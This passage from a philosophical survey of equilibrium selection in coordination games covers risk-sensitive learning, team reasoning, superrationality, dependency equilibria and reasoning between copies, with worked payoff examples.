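Suppose Ann and Bob face Aumann's payoffs, except that a lone stag hunter gets a tiny positive amount, because Kuhle assumes all payoffs are positive. Bob plans to hunt hare, but in each round he has a 1 per cent chance of preparing for stag by mistake and going through with it. Ann can prepare for stag every time and go ahead only when she sees Bob carrying stag gear. If her signals are perfect and each delay reduces the value of the payoffs by 0.1 per cent, this strategy is worth about 8.2 to her, compared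 with about 7 for hunting hare, so hunting hare is no longer her best reply.

This requires small losses from delay and accurate signals, though. If each delay reduces the payoff by 1 per cent, waiting is worth only about 4.5. If the reduction is 0.1 per cent but one signal in a hundred is wrong, waiting is worth about 4.3, because half the apparent stag hunters are really carrying hare nets. Kuhle proves that as signals become accurate and the losses from delay shrink, the probability that both players end up hunting stag approaches 1 in every equilibrium. This holds however rare the mistakes are, provided their probability stays fixed in this limit.

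The result also depends on each player's power to refuse the hunt. If either player can force it to go ahead at no cost, all three equilibria of the stag hunt reappear, as long as mistakes are rare enough. Ann can no longer wait for a cooperative partner, because Bob can make her hunt stag alone. If forcing the hunt costs more than anyone with hare gear could gain from it, the better outcome is selected again.

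Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, return to large populations with rare mistakes, but change how people evaluate risks. Their learners value an uncertain payoff *R* at

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β*R*)),

where a positive β means that they like risk and a negative β that they dislike it. As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and stag is the better choice only if more than seven-eighths of the population hunts stag. As β rises, the required share falls. It reaches one-half when β is about 0.47, and above that value a large population settles on stag. People with this β would value an even chance of 9 or nothing at about 7.6, although its average is only 4.5, so they have to like risk a great deal. In Hi-Lo, large populations settle on Hi whatever their attitude to risk.

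This is closer to the earlier result than it seems. For a positive β, choosing the option with the highest value is the same as maximising the average of e^(β*R*). The learners therefore behave like ordinary players of a game with these transformed payoffs, and the population settles on that game's risk-dominant equilibrium. If the original payoffs are amounts of money, the model shows how a taste for risk can help people coordinate. But if the original payoffs already reflect everything the players care about, including risk, the transformation replaces the stag hunt with a different game.

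### Do these results bear on rationality?

Van Damme and Carlsson think a theory of equilibrium selection should start from individual decisions, and complain that arguments for the better equilibrium come close to "simply postulating collective rationality". They also doubt that the better equilibrium is always the more appealing one. For example, a bet might pay you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and cost you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate to take it, even if they could talk to the stranger first.

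Morris and Shin add that models often have several equilibria only because theorists simplify by assuming that payoffs are common knowledge and that players are certain of each other's behaviour. On this view, a realistic account of what people know or how they learn is enough to explain any selection among equilibria.

Critics reply that such an account may predict what people will do without showing that doing it is rational. A commenter on *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* asks whether these processes bear on rationality itself or only on how limited agents come to behave. The reply concedes that the failure of agents with limited rationality to reach an equilibrium is not a compelling argument about what highly rational agents should do. The same must hold when they succeed, so if a population of imitators settles on Hi, it doesn't follow that two rational strangers have a reason to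 choose it.

The criticism has less force against global games, whose players are fully rational. Someone who really has a slightly noisy signal of 3 in the example above should choose the safe option, given how the other player will reason. But the pair would still do better if both chose the risky option. Evolution can also give a player a reason indirectly, by establishing a convention, but a convention of choosing Lo would give her an equally good reason to choose Lo.

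Most of these methods, even when they select Hi, do so for a reason that has little to do with its being better for both players. Mailath and colleagues' model selects Hi because it takes fewer mistakes to leave Lo than to leave Hi. In the altered stag hunt, each player loses 8 points whenever the other hunts stag. This leaves the best replies the same as in Aumann's game, so the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium is also the same. The model therefore selects hare in both games, although the pair does better with stag in Aumann's game and with hare in the altered one.

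Aumann and Sorin's model leads to whichever outcome is better for both players, but only because each has time to teach the other, and Aumann and Sorin see no hope of such a result in a game played once. Peski's small groups come closest to choosing an outcome because it is better for all their members. But Peski assumes that they can do this and takes no position on how they do it, which is all there is to explain when the group is two people playing Hi-Lo.

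## The group as the agent: team reasoning

In Hi-Lo, each player has to choose alone, so the two can't move to the better outcome together. But Ann can ask what she and Bob should do, see that the answer is (Hi, Hi), and choose Hi as her part of it. If Bob reasons the same way, he will choose Hi too. In team reasoning, each player asks which combination of actions is best for the group, then does their own part in it. Ann doesn't start from a prediction of Bob's choice, so the regress doesn't arise.

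A sceptic will reply that choosing Hi still does Ann no good if Bob chooses Lo. A theory of team reasoning therefore has to explain when Ann can ask "What should we do?" and why the answer gives her a reason to act even though she controls only her own choice.

### Utilitarian origins

Team reasoning grew out of the dispute between act- and rule-utilitarians, and Sugden counts Hodgson among its founders. Hodgson thought that the problem act-utilitarians face in Hi-Lo would also undermine their promises. Suppose Ann and Bob care only about the overall good, know this about each other, and have no habit of keeping promises. Ann promises to meet Bob at the station clock. Going there does good only if Bob goes too. He will go only if he expects her to, and he can expect that only if going is the best thing for her to do. Since that depends on whether he goes, her promise gives neither of them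 a new reason to go.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, traced the dispute to two demands that both seem reasonable. Each person should do as much good as possible in her circumstances, and each group should do the same in its circumstances. In his best-known example, Whiff and Poof must each decide at the same time whether to push a button. The numbers are the total good that results.

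| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done the best he could, since pushing alone would have turned 6 into 0. Both have satisfied act-utilitarianism, but together they have missed the 10. They would also have satisfied it if both had pushed. Regan thinks writers on the subject often confuse the claim that everybody's following act-utilitarianism is compatible with the best result, which is true here, with the claim that it guarantees the best result, which is false.

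The rule "do what would be best if everyone did it" has the opposite fault. It requires Whiff to push even when Poof certainly won't, which produces 0 instead of 6.

Regan proves that no theory of the traditional kinds can have all the properties a utilitarian should want. The button example illustrates why. Suppose neither man has pushed, and we apply a theory that depends only on what they did. If both acted rightly under the theory, people can follow it and still miss the best result. But if Whiff acted wrongly, then he should have pushed alone, which would have done less good. A better theory has to cover how people decide as well as what they do.

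His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore has two steps. Each person first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate in producing the best results. He then does his part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they both push. If Poof has already decided not to push, Whiff should conclude that Poof isn't available and make the best of a bad situation by not pushing either, as *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains.

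The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in 1936. Jonathan Harrison, one of the few people to notice the suggestion, dismissed it as circular or self-contradictory. The objection is understandable, since Whiff's willingness to co-operate seems to depend on Poof's, and Poof's on Whiff's. Regan argues at length that the idea is neither circular nor self-contradictory, though he admits it raises serious difficulties.

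Hayward revives this argument in *Doing Our Best*. Altruists who follow individual reasons often do worse than those who follow team reasons, and Hayward concludes that utilitarians should treat both kinds of reason as fundamental.

Regan's theory is a moral theory in which everyone has the same goal, the good of the world. Sugden (from 1993) and Bacharach (from 1999) applied the idea to groups of any size with any shared goal, such as two footballers who want to score or two strangers playing for money.

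### The reasoning step by step

Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, write team reasoning out as an argument with premises and a conclusion. In simplified form:

1. We are the members of this group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, meaning that she thinks of it as a single agent with a single goal.
3. Each of us wants the group to get the highest payoff it can.
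4. Exactly one combination of actions gives it that payoff.

So each of us should do her part in that combination.

They imagine the members at an open meeting, where someone reads out each premise and everyone accepts it. People who can't meet, like the players of Hi-Lo, can each work through the argument alone if the last three premises are common knowledge among them.

If the group has only one member, team reasoning becomes ordinary individual reasoning: I want the highest payoff, this action gives it to me, so I should do it. Gold and Sugden think that anyone who accepts this argument for one person should accept it for a group, unless the idea of a group agent makes no sense. They don't claim that a pair of players has a mind. Ann does the thinking, and the intention to choose Hi is hers, but she can't state her reasons without mentioning the pair.

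The move from "we should choose (Hi, Hi)" to "I should choose Hi" is safe only when each member of the group can count on the others to make it. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) reports Bacharach's defence of the move: if Ann thinks that she and Bob should both keep left when they meet on a path, she is committed to thinking that she should keep left herself. But the move fails for a row player whose partner has misread the instructions and is about to choose Lo. The team-reasoning argument doesn't apply to her, because her partner doesn't know which combination is best, so the fourth premise is not common knowledge.

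Gold adds that ordinary decision theory relies on a similar step. Someone who plans to save money over a year has to act on the plan on particular days, and on any of them she may have an incentive to spend. Explaining why she should do today's part of her own plan is as hard as explaining why a member of a group should do her part in the group's plan.

Team reasoning cannot settle the choice when two combinations tie for best, as in the coin game. But it completes Bacharach's account of salience, which turned the choice between one red object and two blue ones into a Hi-Lo game. Players who reason as a team both take the red object, because no other plan they can both describe gives them as good a chance of matching.

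Players can also reach the same outcome by either kind of reasoning. If Ann and Bob each think the other is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo, they will both choose Hi as individuals. Gold and Sugden use the difference in reasoning to explain what it is for people to act together. Suppose two people often want the same thing, and by custom one always takes it and the other backs down to avoid a fight. Each makes a best reply to a correct belief about the other, and both know this, but they are hardly acting as a team. Some philosophers who have tried to define joint action by what each person intends and expects have trouble excluding this case. Gold and Sugden exclude it because each person considered only what he himself should do.

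### Why caring about the other player is not enough

Team reasoning differs from altruism. As in the Footballers' Problem, giving weight to the other player's payoff leaves a Hi-Lo table unchanged, because the two payoffs are always equal. (Lo, Lo) is therefore still an equilibrium, even for complete altruists. Gold and Colman conclude that a change in what the players want can't explain the choice of Hi without a change in who is deciding. An individual compares Hi with Lo while holding the other player's choice fixed, whereas a team compares all four combinations and can reject (Lo, Lo) because (Hi, Hi) is better.

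Concern for the other player makes a difference in Aumann's stag hunt, where the payoffs at a mismatch are unequal. If each player weights both payoffs equally, a mismatch is worth 4 to each, while (C, C) is still worth 9 and (D, D) 7. Ann should then hunt stag if she thinks the probability that Bob will is above 3/8, compared with 7/8 if she cares only about herself. Both equilibria remain. But if she gives her own payoff a weight below 1/8 and Bob's the rest, she should hunt stag whatever he does, because even if he hunts hare, he does better when she isn't competing for hares. Sufficiently extreme altruism can therefore solve this stag hunt, but it can't solve Hi-Lo, where the players' payoffs are always equal and reweighting them changes nothing.

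Gold reports a more general result of Bacharach's about players he called benefactors, who all adopt the team's payoff as their own but still make best replies as individuals. The best plan for the team is always an equilibrium among benefactors, but they can also have worse equilibria.

Duijf argued that a less familiar kind of preference can do better, where people care about the group actions they take part in. In his proposal, a player who chooses Hi gets credit for taking part in (Hi, Hi), which is worth 2 to the pair, even if the other player chooses Lo. A player who chooses Lo gets credit only for (Lo, Lo), which is worth 1. If a player cares only about this credit, Hi is better for her whatever the other player does, and she needs no team reasoning to choose it.

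Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that nobody doubted that some set of payoffs could produce the same choices. A simple recipe does it for any theory that predicts what players will choose: give everyone 1 if they all choose as the theory predicts, and 0 otherwise. For team reasoning in Hi-Lo, the new table is:

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
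| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Hi is now sometimes better than Lo and never worse. (Lo, Lo) is still an equilibrium, but only because a player who switched to Hi alone would get the same payoff. The same recipe could also imitate a theory that predicted everyone would choose Lo, if we moved the 1s to the opposite corner. So finding payoffs that fit team reasoners' choices doesn't show that those payoffs explain the choices.

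Colman also objects that changing the payoffs makes no sense when the original ones already represent everything the players want. Ann prefers (Lo, Lo) to a mismatch in Hi-Lo but is indifferent between them in the new table, so the new table describes someone with different preferences. This objection seems decisive against the claim that new payoffs solve Hi-Lo itself. If the original table lists only money, Duijf's motive is at least possible, since some people may value having done their part even when others haven't.

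### When only some players identify with the group

Common knowledge that everybody identifies with the group is a strong assumption, and Bacharach developed a theory that doesn't need it. He thought that identification depends on how a person frames a problem, which she doesn't control. Karpus and Gold compare framing to the picture that people can see as either a goblet or two faces, but not both at once. Similarly, someone may see Hi-Lo as a problem "for me" or "for us".

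Bacharach expected the second frame to be more likely when the game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as Hi-Lo and the stag hunt do. He expected it to be less likely when a player could gain by double-crossing a partner who does her part for the team. Facts outside the payoff table, such as belonging to the same social group or meeting face to face, could also matter.

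In Bacharach's theory, each player identifies with the group with probability ω, independently of the others. Those who identify choose the plan with the highest expected payoff for the team, allowing for the chance that other members won't follow it. Bacharach assumed that everyone knows ω. Gold and Sugden assume that only the identifiers do, because a person who doesn't see a problem as one for "us" can hardly have a view on how likely others are to see it that way. They compare the identifiers to members of an underground organisation who don't know who most of the other members are but know that every member has taken the same oath.

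Take Aumann's stag hunt, and let the team's payoff be the sum of the players' payoffs. This is 18 if both hunt stag, 14 if both hunt hare and 8 if they differ. Suppose that anyone who doesn't identify hunts hare. If the identifiers also hunt hare, the team gets 14 for certain. If the identifiers hunt stag, it can expect

ω² × 18 + 2ω(1 − ω) × 8 + (1 − ω)² × 14 = 14 − 12ω + 16ω².

The three terms on the left cover the cases in which both players identify, only one does, and neither does. The total exceeds 14 when 16ω² > 12ω, or ω > 3/4. Having only Ann hunt stag if she identifies is never better than having both players hunt hare, since it yields 8 instead of 14 whenever she carries it out.

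Let ω be 0.8. The stag plan is then worth 14.64 to the team, so Ann should hunt stag if she identifies with the team. But hunting hare would be better for her individually, giving her 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8 on average, compared with 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 for stag. When ω is between 3/4 and 7/8, team reasoning thus requires her to choose an action that isn't her best reply, even though (C, C) is an equilibrium.

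The figure of 3/4 also depends on comparing the plans before anyone knows who identifies. Ann already knows that she identifies when she decides. If she counts only the cases in which she identifies, the stag plan is worth 18ω + 8(1 − ω) = 8 + 10ω, which exceeds 14 when ω is above 3/5. Her threshold is lower because she leaves out the cases in which Bob identifies, she doesn't, and he hunts stag alone. At ω = 0.7, she values the stag plan at 15 and the hare plan at 14, although the stag plan was worth only 13.44 beforehand. Bob would find the same if he identified. Bacharach's identifiers compare the plans from the earlier point of view, which is that of the whole group and not just of the members who turn out to identify with it.

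The theory also needs an assumption about what players who don't identify with the group do, because best-reply reasoning doesn't settle this in games with several equilibria. In Hi-Lo, if these players are equally likely to choose either option, identifiers should choose Hi however small ω is. If these players all choose Lo, identifiers should choose Hi only when ω is above 2/3.

### Sugden's conditions

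Sugden rejects the advice that Bacharach's theory gives Ann when ω is 0.8. He sees team reasoning as a way for people to cooperate for mutual advantage, so nobody should end up worse off because of it. His theory adds two conditions.

The first is assurance. A player should act on team reasoning only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its goal and will act on team reasoning too. Gold and Colman point out that, in Bacharach's terms, this suggests ω must be 1. A public announcement or past experience might provide the assurance. For example, someone who lives where people always give directions to strangers has some evidence that others will do their part.

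Even with this assurance, she has to decide whether she wants to reason this way. Bacharach thought that team reasoning was valid for anyone who identifies with a group, whereas Sugden says only that many people endorse it. Gold notes that a person can be sure that the others will do their part without endorsing team reasoning herself, or endorse it without having any assurance that they will.

The second condition is mutual benefit, which in Sugden's later work means that each player must get more than she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. In Aumann's stag hunt, a player who hunts hare is guaranteed at least 7. If both hunt stag (C, C), each gets 9 and the condition is met, but if both hunt hare (D, D), each gets exactly 7 and it is not.

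The condition is much weaker in Hi-Lo. The most a player can guarantee herself on average is 2/3, by choosing Hi one time in three. (Lo, Lo) pays 1, so it meets the condition. Sugden accepts this and allows that an established convention can be a solution for a team even when another would be better for everyone. Two friends who always meet at the worse of two cafés still gain from meeting, and each does her part by going there.

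This version fits real conventions well, since people often cooperate by following rules that nobody would have chosen. But it gives up the original advantage of team reasoning, which was to explain why Hi rather than Lo is the right choice. Gold and Colman therefore leave it out of their defence of the theory.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The two theories differ most sharply in the prisoner's dilemma, where C again means cooperating and D defecting:

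| Prisoner's dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Unlike a principle that only selects among equilibria, team reasoning can recommend cooperation, because a team compares whole outcomes, regardless of whether a member could gain by deviating alone.

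This seems to give Ann two sound arguments with opposite conclusions. As an individual she should defect, while as a member of the pair she should cooperate. Gold and Sugden reply that the premises are inconsistent, because one argument treats Ann as the agent and the other the pair, and she can't reason from both at once. She may well feel drawn to both, but she can't work out whose goal to start from by reasoning about how best to achieve a goal.

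If the team's payoff is again the sum, it is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. With everyone else defecting, a plan for identifiers to cooperate is worth

2 + 6ω − 2ω²,

which is more than 2 for any ω above zero. Bacharach's theory can therefore require Ann to cooperate even when she is almost certain that Bob will defect. She would get nothing, but the pair would get 5 instead of 2. Sugden's theory would not require this, because she has no assurance about Bob and would get less than the 1 she could guarantee by defecting. If each had assurance about the other, both theories would recommend cooperation.

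Bacharach's result depends on using the sum, but he didn't insist on the sum. He thought evidence should settle what teams value, and he expected fairness to matter. If the team valued a split of 5 and nothing at only 1 because it was so unfair, identifiers should cooperate only when ω is above 1/3. But Bacharach allowed that a team's goal might be bad for some of its members, and he thought group identification could explain why people are willing to die for a nationalist movement.

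He also used the theory to explain why people disagree about this game. Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50 per cent of participants typically cooperate when they play it once, anonymously and for money. On Bacharach's account, cooperators see a problem for "us" and defectors see a problem for "me", which would also explain why each choice seems obviously right to some people.

The economist Ken Binmore has called arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if the payoffs represent what the players want, a rational player must defect, and anyone who cooperates must have different payoffs. Gold accepts his view of rationality but not his assumption that only individuals can be agents. The payoffs in the table represent what each player wants when she takes herself to be the agent. A player who takes the pair to be the agent acts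 on the pair's payoffs, which can differ from those in the table.

This reply makes cooperation possible in theory, but the prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence than Hi-Lo that such a change of agent ever happens. With the payoffs above, ordinary concern for the other player is enough for cooperation. If both players give equal weight to each other's payoffs, a mismatch becomes worth 2.5 to each, so C is better than D whether the other player chooses C (3 against 2.5) or D (2.5 against 1). Gold and Colman say that this weighting turns the game into a Hi-Lo game, in which the players would still need team reasoning, but it doesn't do so with these payoffs.

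Gold and Colman's claim does hold for prisoner's dilemmas in which the payoffs at a mismatch add up to less than those at (D, D). Suppose that (C, C) pays 5 each, (D, D) pays 4 each, and a mismatch pays 6 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. Averaging the two players' payoffs with equal weights gives each player 5 at (C, C), 4 at (D, D) and 3 at a mismatch. Both (C, C) and (D, D) are then equilibria, and both players do better at (C, C).

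### Does the theory assume what it sets out to explain?

The step-by-step argument requires common knowledge that both players identify with the pair. A critic may object that this assumes the coordination it is meant to explain. If Ann can assume that Bob is on the team, she can assume that he will choose Hi, so unsurprisingly she should choose Hi too.

But the premise specifies who is deciding without mentioning Hi, and the players work out what to choose from the payoffs. The same premise leads to stag in Aumann's stag hunt and to hare in the altered version, where hare is better for the pair. The standard theory makes the same kind of assumption, namely that it is common knowledge that each player maximises her own payoff. That assumption is no weaker, but it doesn't determine which option the players should choose in Hi-Lo.

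Ann also does not need a separate prediction that Bob will do his part. Gold and Sugden point out that the argument requires her to do her part only when it requires Bob to do his. If the argument is valid and both players are known to be able to follow it, each can count on the other.

Sugden can't give this answer, because he doesn't claim that team reasoning is valid. His version includes the premise that the other players endorse and act on team reasoning, so it is defined partly by whether other people use it. This resembles the circularity that Harrison saw in Harrod's proposal. Gold and Sugden answer with the example of a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. Each country commits itself by ratifying, but doesn't have to act until then. Such a treaty isn't circular, and a person can commit herself to team reasoning on the same terms.

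The treaty shows that the commitment is coherent, but not that two strangers could act on it. A government can look up which countries have ratified, but Ann and Bob may both have endorsed team reasoning without either knowing this about the other. Neither then has the assurance that Sugden requires, and they face the regress again. The assurance has to come from an announcement or from past experience, so Sugden's account relies partly on history, as Lewis's account of convention does. History plays a smaller role for Sugden, though, because experience of people doing their part for a team could guide Ann in a game that nobody has played before, whereas a convention of choosing Hi helps only in games that people recognise as similar.

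Bacharach's players avoid this circle because they identify with the group without waiting for one another. Each needs to know only the probability, ω, that the other identifies too. Bacharach thought that people who come to see a problem as one for "us" also get a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This is a claim about psychology, and the estimate matters more in some games than in others. In Aumann's stag hunt, a player who identifies would hunt hare if she put ω at 0.7 and stag if she put it at 0.8. In Hi-Lo she would choose Hi at either value, even if she expected everyone who didn't identify to choose Lo. But if Ann sees Hi-Lo only as a problem for herself, Bacharach's theory doesn't imply that she ought to see it differently.

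## Linked choices and imagined agreements

A player who sees Hi-Lo only as a problem for herself could still have a reason to choose Hi if she believed the other player's choice would match her own. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will do whatever she does. She then expects 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo, so she should choose Hi. She can infer Bob's choice from her own, so she doesn't have to predict it first or think of the pair as an agent. But it is hard to say why she should believe that Bob's choice will match hers, and whether she may act on that belief when nothing she does affects him.

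### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), gives the best-known argument for such a belief. In 1983 he asked twenty friends to play a single prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, for the payoffs in the table above, in dollars. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. He told them to care only about their own winnings and not to consult anyone. Of the first seven friends whose answers he describes, five defected, and one of the two who cooperated had tossed a coin. Sidney Nagel said that he had wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because nothing he did would affect anyone else's choice.

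Hofstadter thought the defectors had missed a step. If reasoning alone determines the answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, without either influencing the other. Rational players will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each is better off if all cooperate. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational. In Hi-Lo, the same argument rules out the mismatches and leaves a choice between payoffs of 2 and 1.

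The comparison with arithmetic assumes that there is a uniquely rational answer. Both children get 39 because it was the correct answer before either of them started. If rationality permits both Hi and Lo, two rational players can choose differently, just as two people can when asked for any number above 100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's indirect argument also assumes a unique solution, and it leaves both (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) as candidates. Hofstadter goes further by letting each player compare the candidates and pick the better one. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, he never published a full theory, but his examples suggest that a superrational player of a symmetric game reasons as if she also controlled the other player's policy.

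Players who reason alike can still act differently if they randomize. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars if nobody else sends one. If all of them send one, or none of them does, nobody wins. But if each sends one with probability 1/20, there is about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one person will send a telegram and win.

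Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, build this possibility into a general method for symmetric games. Each player assumes that the other will use the same probabilities as she does, and picks the probabilities that are best for her on that assumption. If both players of Hi-Lo choose Hi with probability *p*, each can expect

2*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

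This is highest at *p* = 1, where it equals 2. It is lowest at *p* = 1/3, the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo, which is therefore the worst choice for two players who think alike. In Aumann's stag hunt, the method selects stag.

Sasidevan and Sinha say their solution is always unique, so players never have to choose among equilibria. The coin game is a counterexample, because both players get 1 if they both choose heads for certain and also if they both choose tails for certain. Ken Binmore had complained about earlier arguments of this kind that considering only the outcomes where both players act alike turns the game into a collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can reach every outcome because they may randomise. But each player still picks one value of *p* for both of them, which is the step Binmore questioned.

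### Weaker links

Hofstadter's argument concerns ideally rational players, whereas social projection theory, which Gold and Colman discuss, concerns ordinary people. Most of them expect others to behave as they do, though usually without certainty. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will match her with probability *r*, whichever option she picks. Hi is worth 2*r* to her and Lo is worth *r*, so she should choose Hi if *r* is above zero. In Aumann's stag hunt, stag is worth 9*r* and hare 7*r* + 8(1 − *r*), so she should hunt stag only if *r* is above 4/5. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, she should cooperate if *r* is above 5/7.

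Hi does so well here partly because Ann thinks a match is equally likely whichever option she picks. Suppose instead that she thinks most people choose Lo. If she chooses Lo, she is 90 per cent sure that Bob will too, but if she chooses Hi, she is only 40 per cent sure that he will. Her choice is still evidence about his, since the probability that he chooses Hi rises from 10 to 40 per cent if she does. But her expected payoff is 0.9 from Lo and only 0.8 from Hi. So if the link between the players' choices is weak, she can still have a reason to choose Lo.

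### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defines an equilibrium for players who believe that their choices are linked. He assigns a probability to each combination of choices, so one player's choice can be evidence about the other's. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every option that a player might choose gives her the highest expected payoff, with each option's payoff calculated from the probabilities given that she chooses it. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the choices are independent, so the probabilities for the other player are the same whatever she does. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also a dependency equilibrium. Probabilities given a choice are undefined if that choice has probability zero, so Spohn gives it a tiny probability and lets that shrink toward zero.

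In a later manuscript on *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus apply the concept to Hi-Lo with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. All four combinations of choices are dependency equilibria. (Lo, Lo) is one because Ann may believe that Bob would still choose Lo if she chose Hi. Even the mismatches are equilibria if each player believes that the other will always do the opposite, since both options then yield 0 and neither player can gain by switching.

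There are also many mixed cases. Suppose the probability is 0.1 that both choose Hi, 0.6 that both choose Lo, and 0.15 for each of the two mismatches. Given that Ann chooses Hi, Bob does too with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, so Hi is worth 0.8 to her. Given that she chooses Lo, he does too with probability 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, so Lo is also worth 0.8.

Full linkage rules out almost all of these equilibria. If each player is certain that the other will match her whatever she does, Hi is worth 2 and Lo is worth 1, and only (Hi, Hi) remains. But the definition of a dependency equilibrium allows any pattern of links, including none. Only the belief that the other player will match singles out Hi, and players could just as consistently believe something else.

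The same freedom makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, which was Spohn's original aim. He proves that any combination of definite choices is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation meets this condition. This freedom also makes the set of equilibria much larger. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, while its dependency equilibria form a space with many dimensions. The paper studies intermediate cases, in which only some of the possible links between players are present.

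Spohn and colleagues accept that selection is an even more pressing problem for dependency equilibria than for Nash equilibria. They point out that Hi-Lo would have a unique solution if rational players had to reject any equilibrium when another is better for everyone. This would be a selection principle much like Harsanyi and Selten's, and players who accept it can apply it to Nash equilibria without any links between their choices.

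Aumann had already allowed players' choices to depend on each other in his correlated equilibrium. A mediator picks a combination of choices at random and privately tells each player her part, and nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In Hi-Lo, for example, the mediator could toss a coin between (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo). But when Ann considers disobeying, she treats Bob's choice as fixed, so her own decision tells her nothing about his. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) therefore uses Spohn's dependency equilibrium instead, and extends it to players with incomplete information about the game. The coin toss in Hi-Lo isn't a dependency equilibrium, because Ann would expect 2 given that she chose Hi and only 1 given that she chose Lo, so she would never choose Lo.

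### Correlation without causation

The usual objection to all these theories is that Ann's choice doesn't cause Bob's. Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists regard reasoning from linked choices as irrational because it mistakes correlation for causation, and that some call it magical thinking. The dispute is between two theories of individual choice. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, evidential decision theory recommends the action a person would be most pleased to learn they had taken. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause.

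Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will match her but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that she will choose Hi. She must then think that there is the same chance that Bob will. Evidential decision theory still values Hi at 2 and Lo at 1. Causal decision theory holds Bob's probabilities fixed and values Hi at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and Lo at 0.8, so it recommends Lo. If she had put the chance at 40 per cent, it would have recommended Hi.

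So the objection has a different effect in Hi-Lo than in the prisoner's dilemma, where causal decision theory recommends defection whatever Ann believes about Bob. In Hi-Lo it only removes the new reason for choosing Hi, without giving her a reason to choose Lo, so she faces the original regress again.

Spohn replies that two things can be correlated because they have a common cause. Two criminals who have worked together for years may have shaped each other's beliefs and desires so thoroughly that each one's decision is evidence about the other's, even after the police separate them. Neither has to believe, magically, that his choice affects the other's. But this doesn't yet show that they should act on the correlation. Umbrella sales in two neighbouring towns may rise and fall together because of the weather, but a shopkeeper can't raise sales in the next town by cutting her own prices.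 A causal decision theorist will say that Ann is in the same position.

Spohn answers that a full model of the decision should include the players' states of mind as causes of what they do. The players could then either maintain the link between them and cooperate, or break it and defect. He only sketches this answer in the 2007 paper. He also thinks Hofstadter's kind of argument, which the philosopher Lawrence Davis had put forward in 1977 as the mirror principle, is too quick. If people in the same situation always act the same way, mutual defection fits the principle as well as mutual cooperation does.

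### Copies

The case for linked choices is much stronger when the players are copies of each other. The shopkeeper can break the correlation by doing something that the weather didn't cause. But suppose two copies reason identically from the same information, and neither does anything at random. If one changes her mind at the last moment, so does the other, so it is impossible for one to choose Hi while the other chooses Lo. A causal decision theorist can still insist that she causes only her own choice, but in Hi-Lo it is hard to see what she gains by taking mismatches into account.

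Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, describes a case of this kind. Somebody has been copied, and the two copies, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which of them they are. Their choices determine what the original person wins:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | good TV and stereo | two good TVs |
| **A chooses 2** | worse TV and stereo | worse TV and good TV |

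The person would rather have a good TV and a stereo than two good TVs. Suppose the prizes in the top row are worth 10 and 6 and those in the bottom row 3 and 5. If a copy expects the other to choose option 1, she gets 10 by choosing it too. Option 2 would give her either 3 or 6, depending on which copy she is, so it is worth 4.5 on average. If she expects the other to choose option 2, then option 2 gives her 5 and option 1 is again worth 4.5. As in Hi-Lo, both copies choosing option 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing option 2.

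Dai notes that whether the worse match is an equilibrium depends on the exact values. Even if it is, he says, the copies can settle on option 1, either beforehand or implicitly. He doesn't explain how they would do so implicitly, which is the problem two strangers would face. Copies, however, are in the same position and will choose alike, so each is in effect choosing between 10 and 5.

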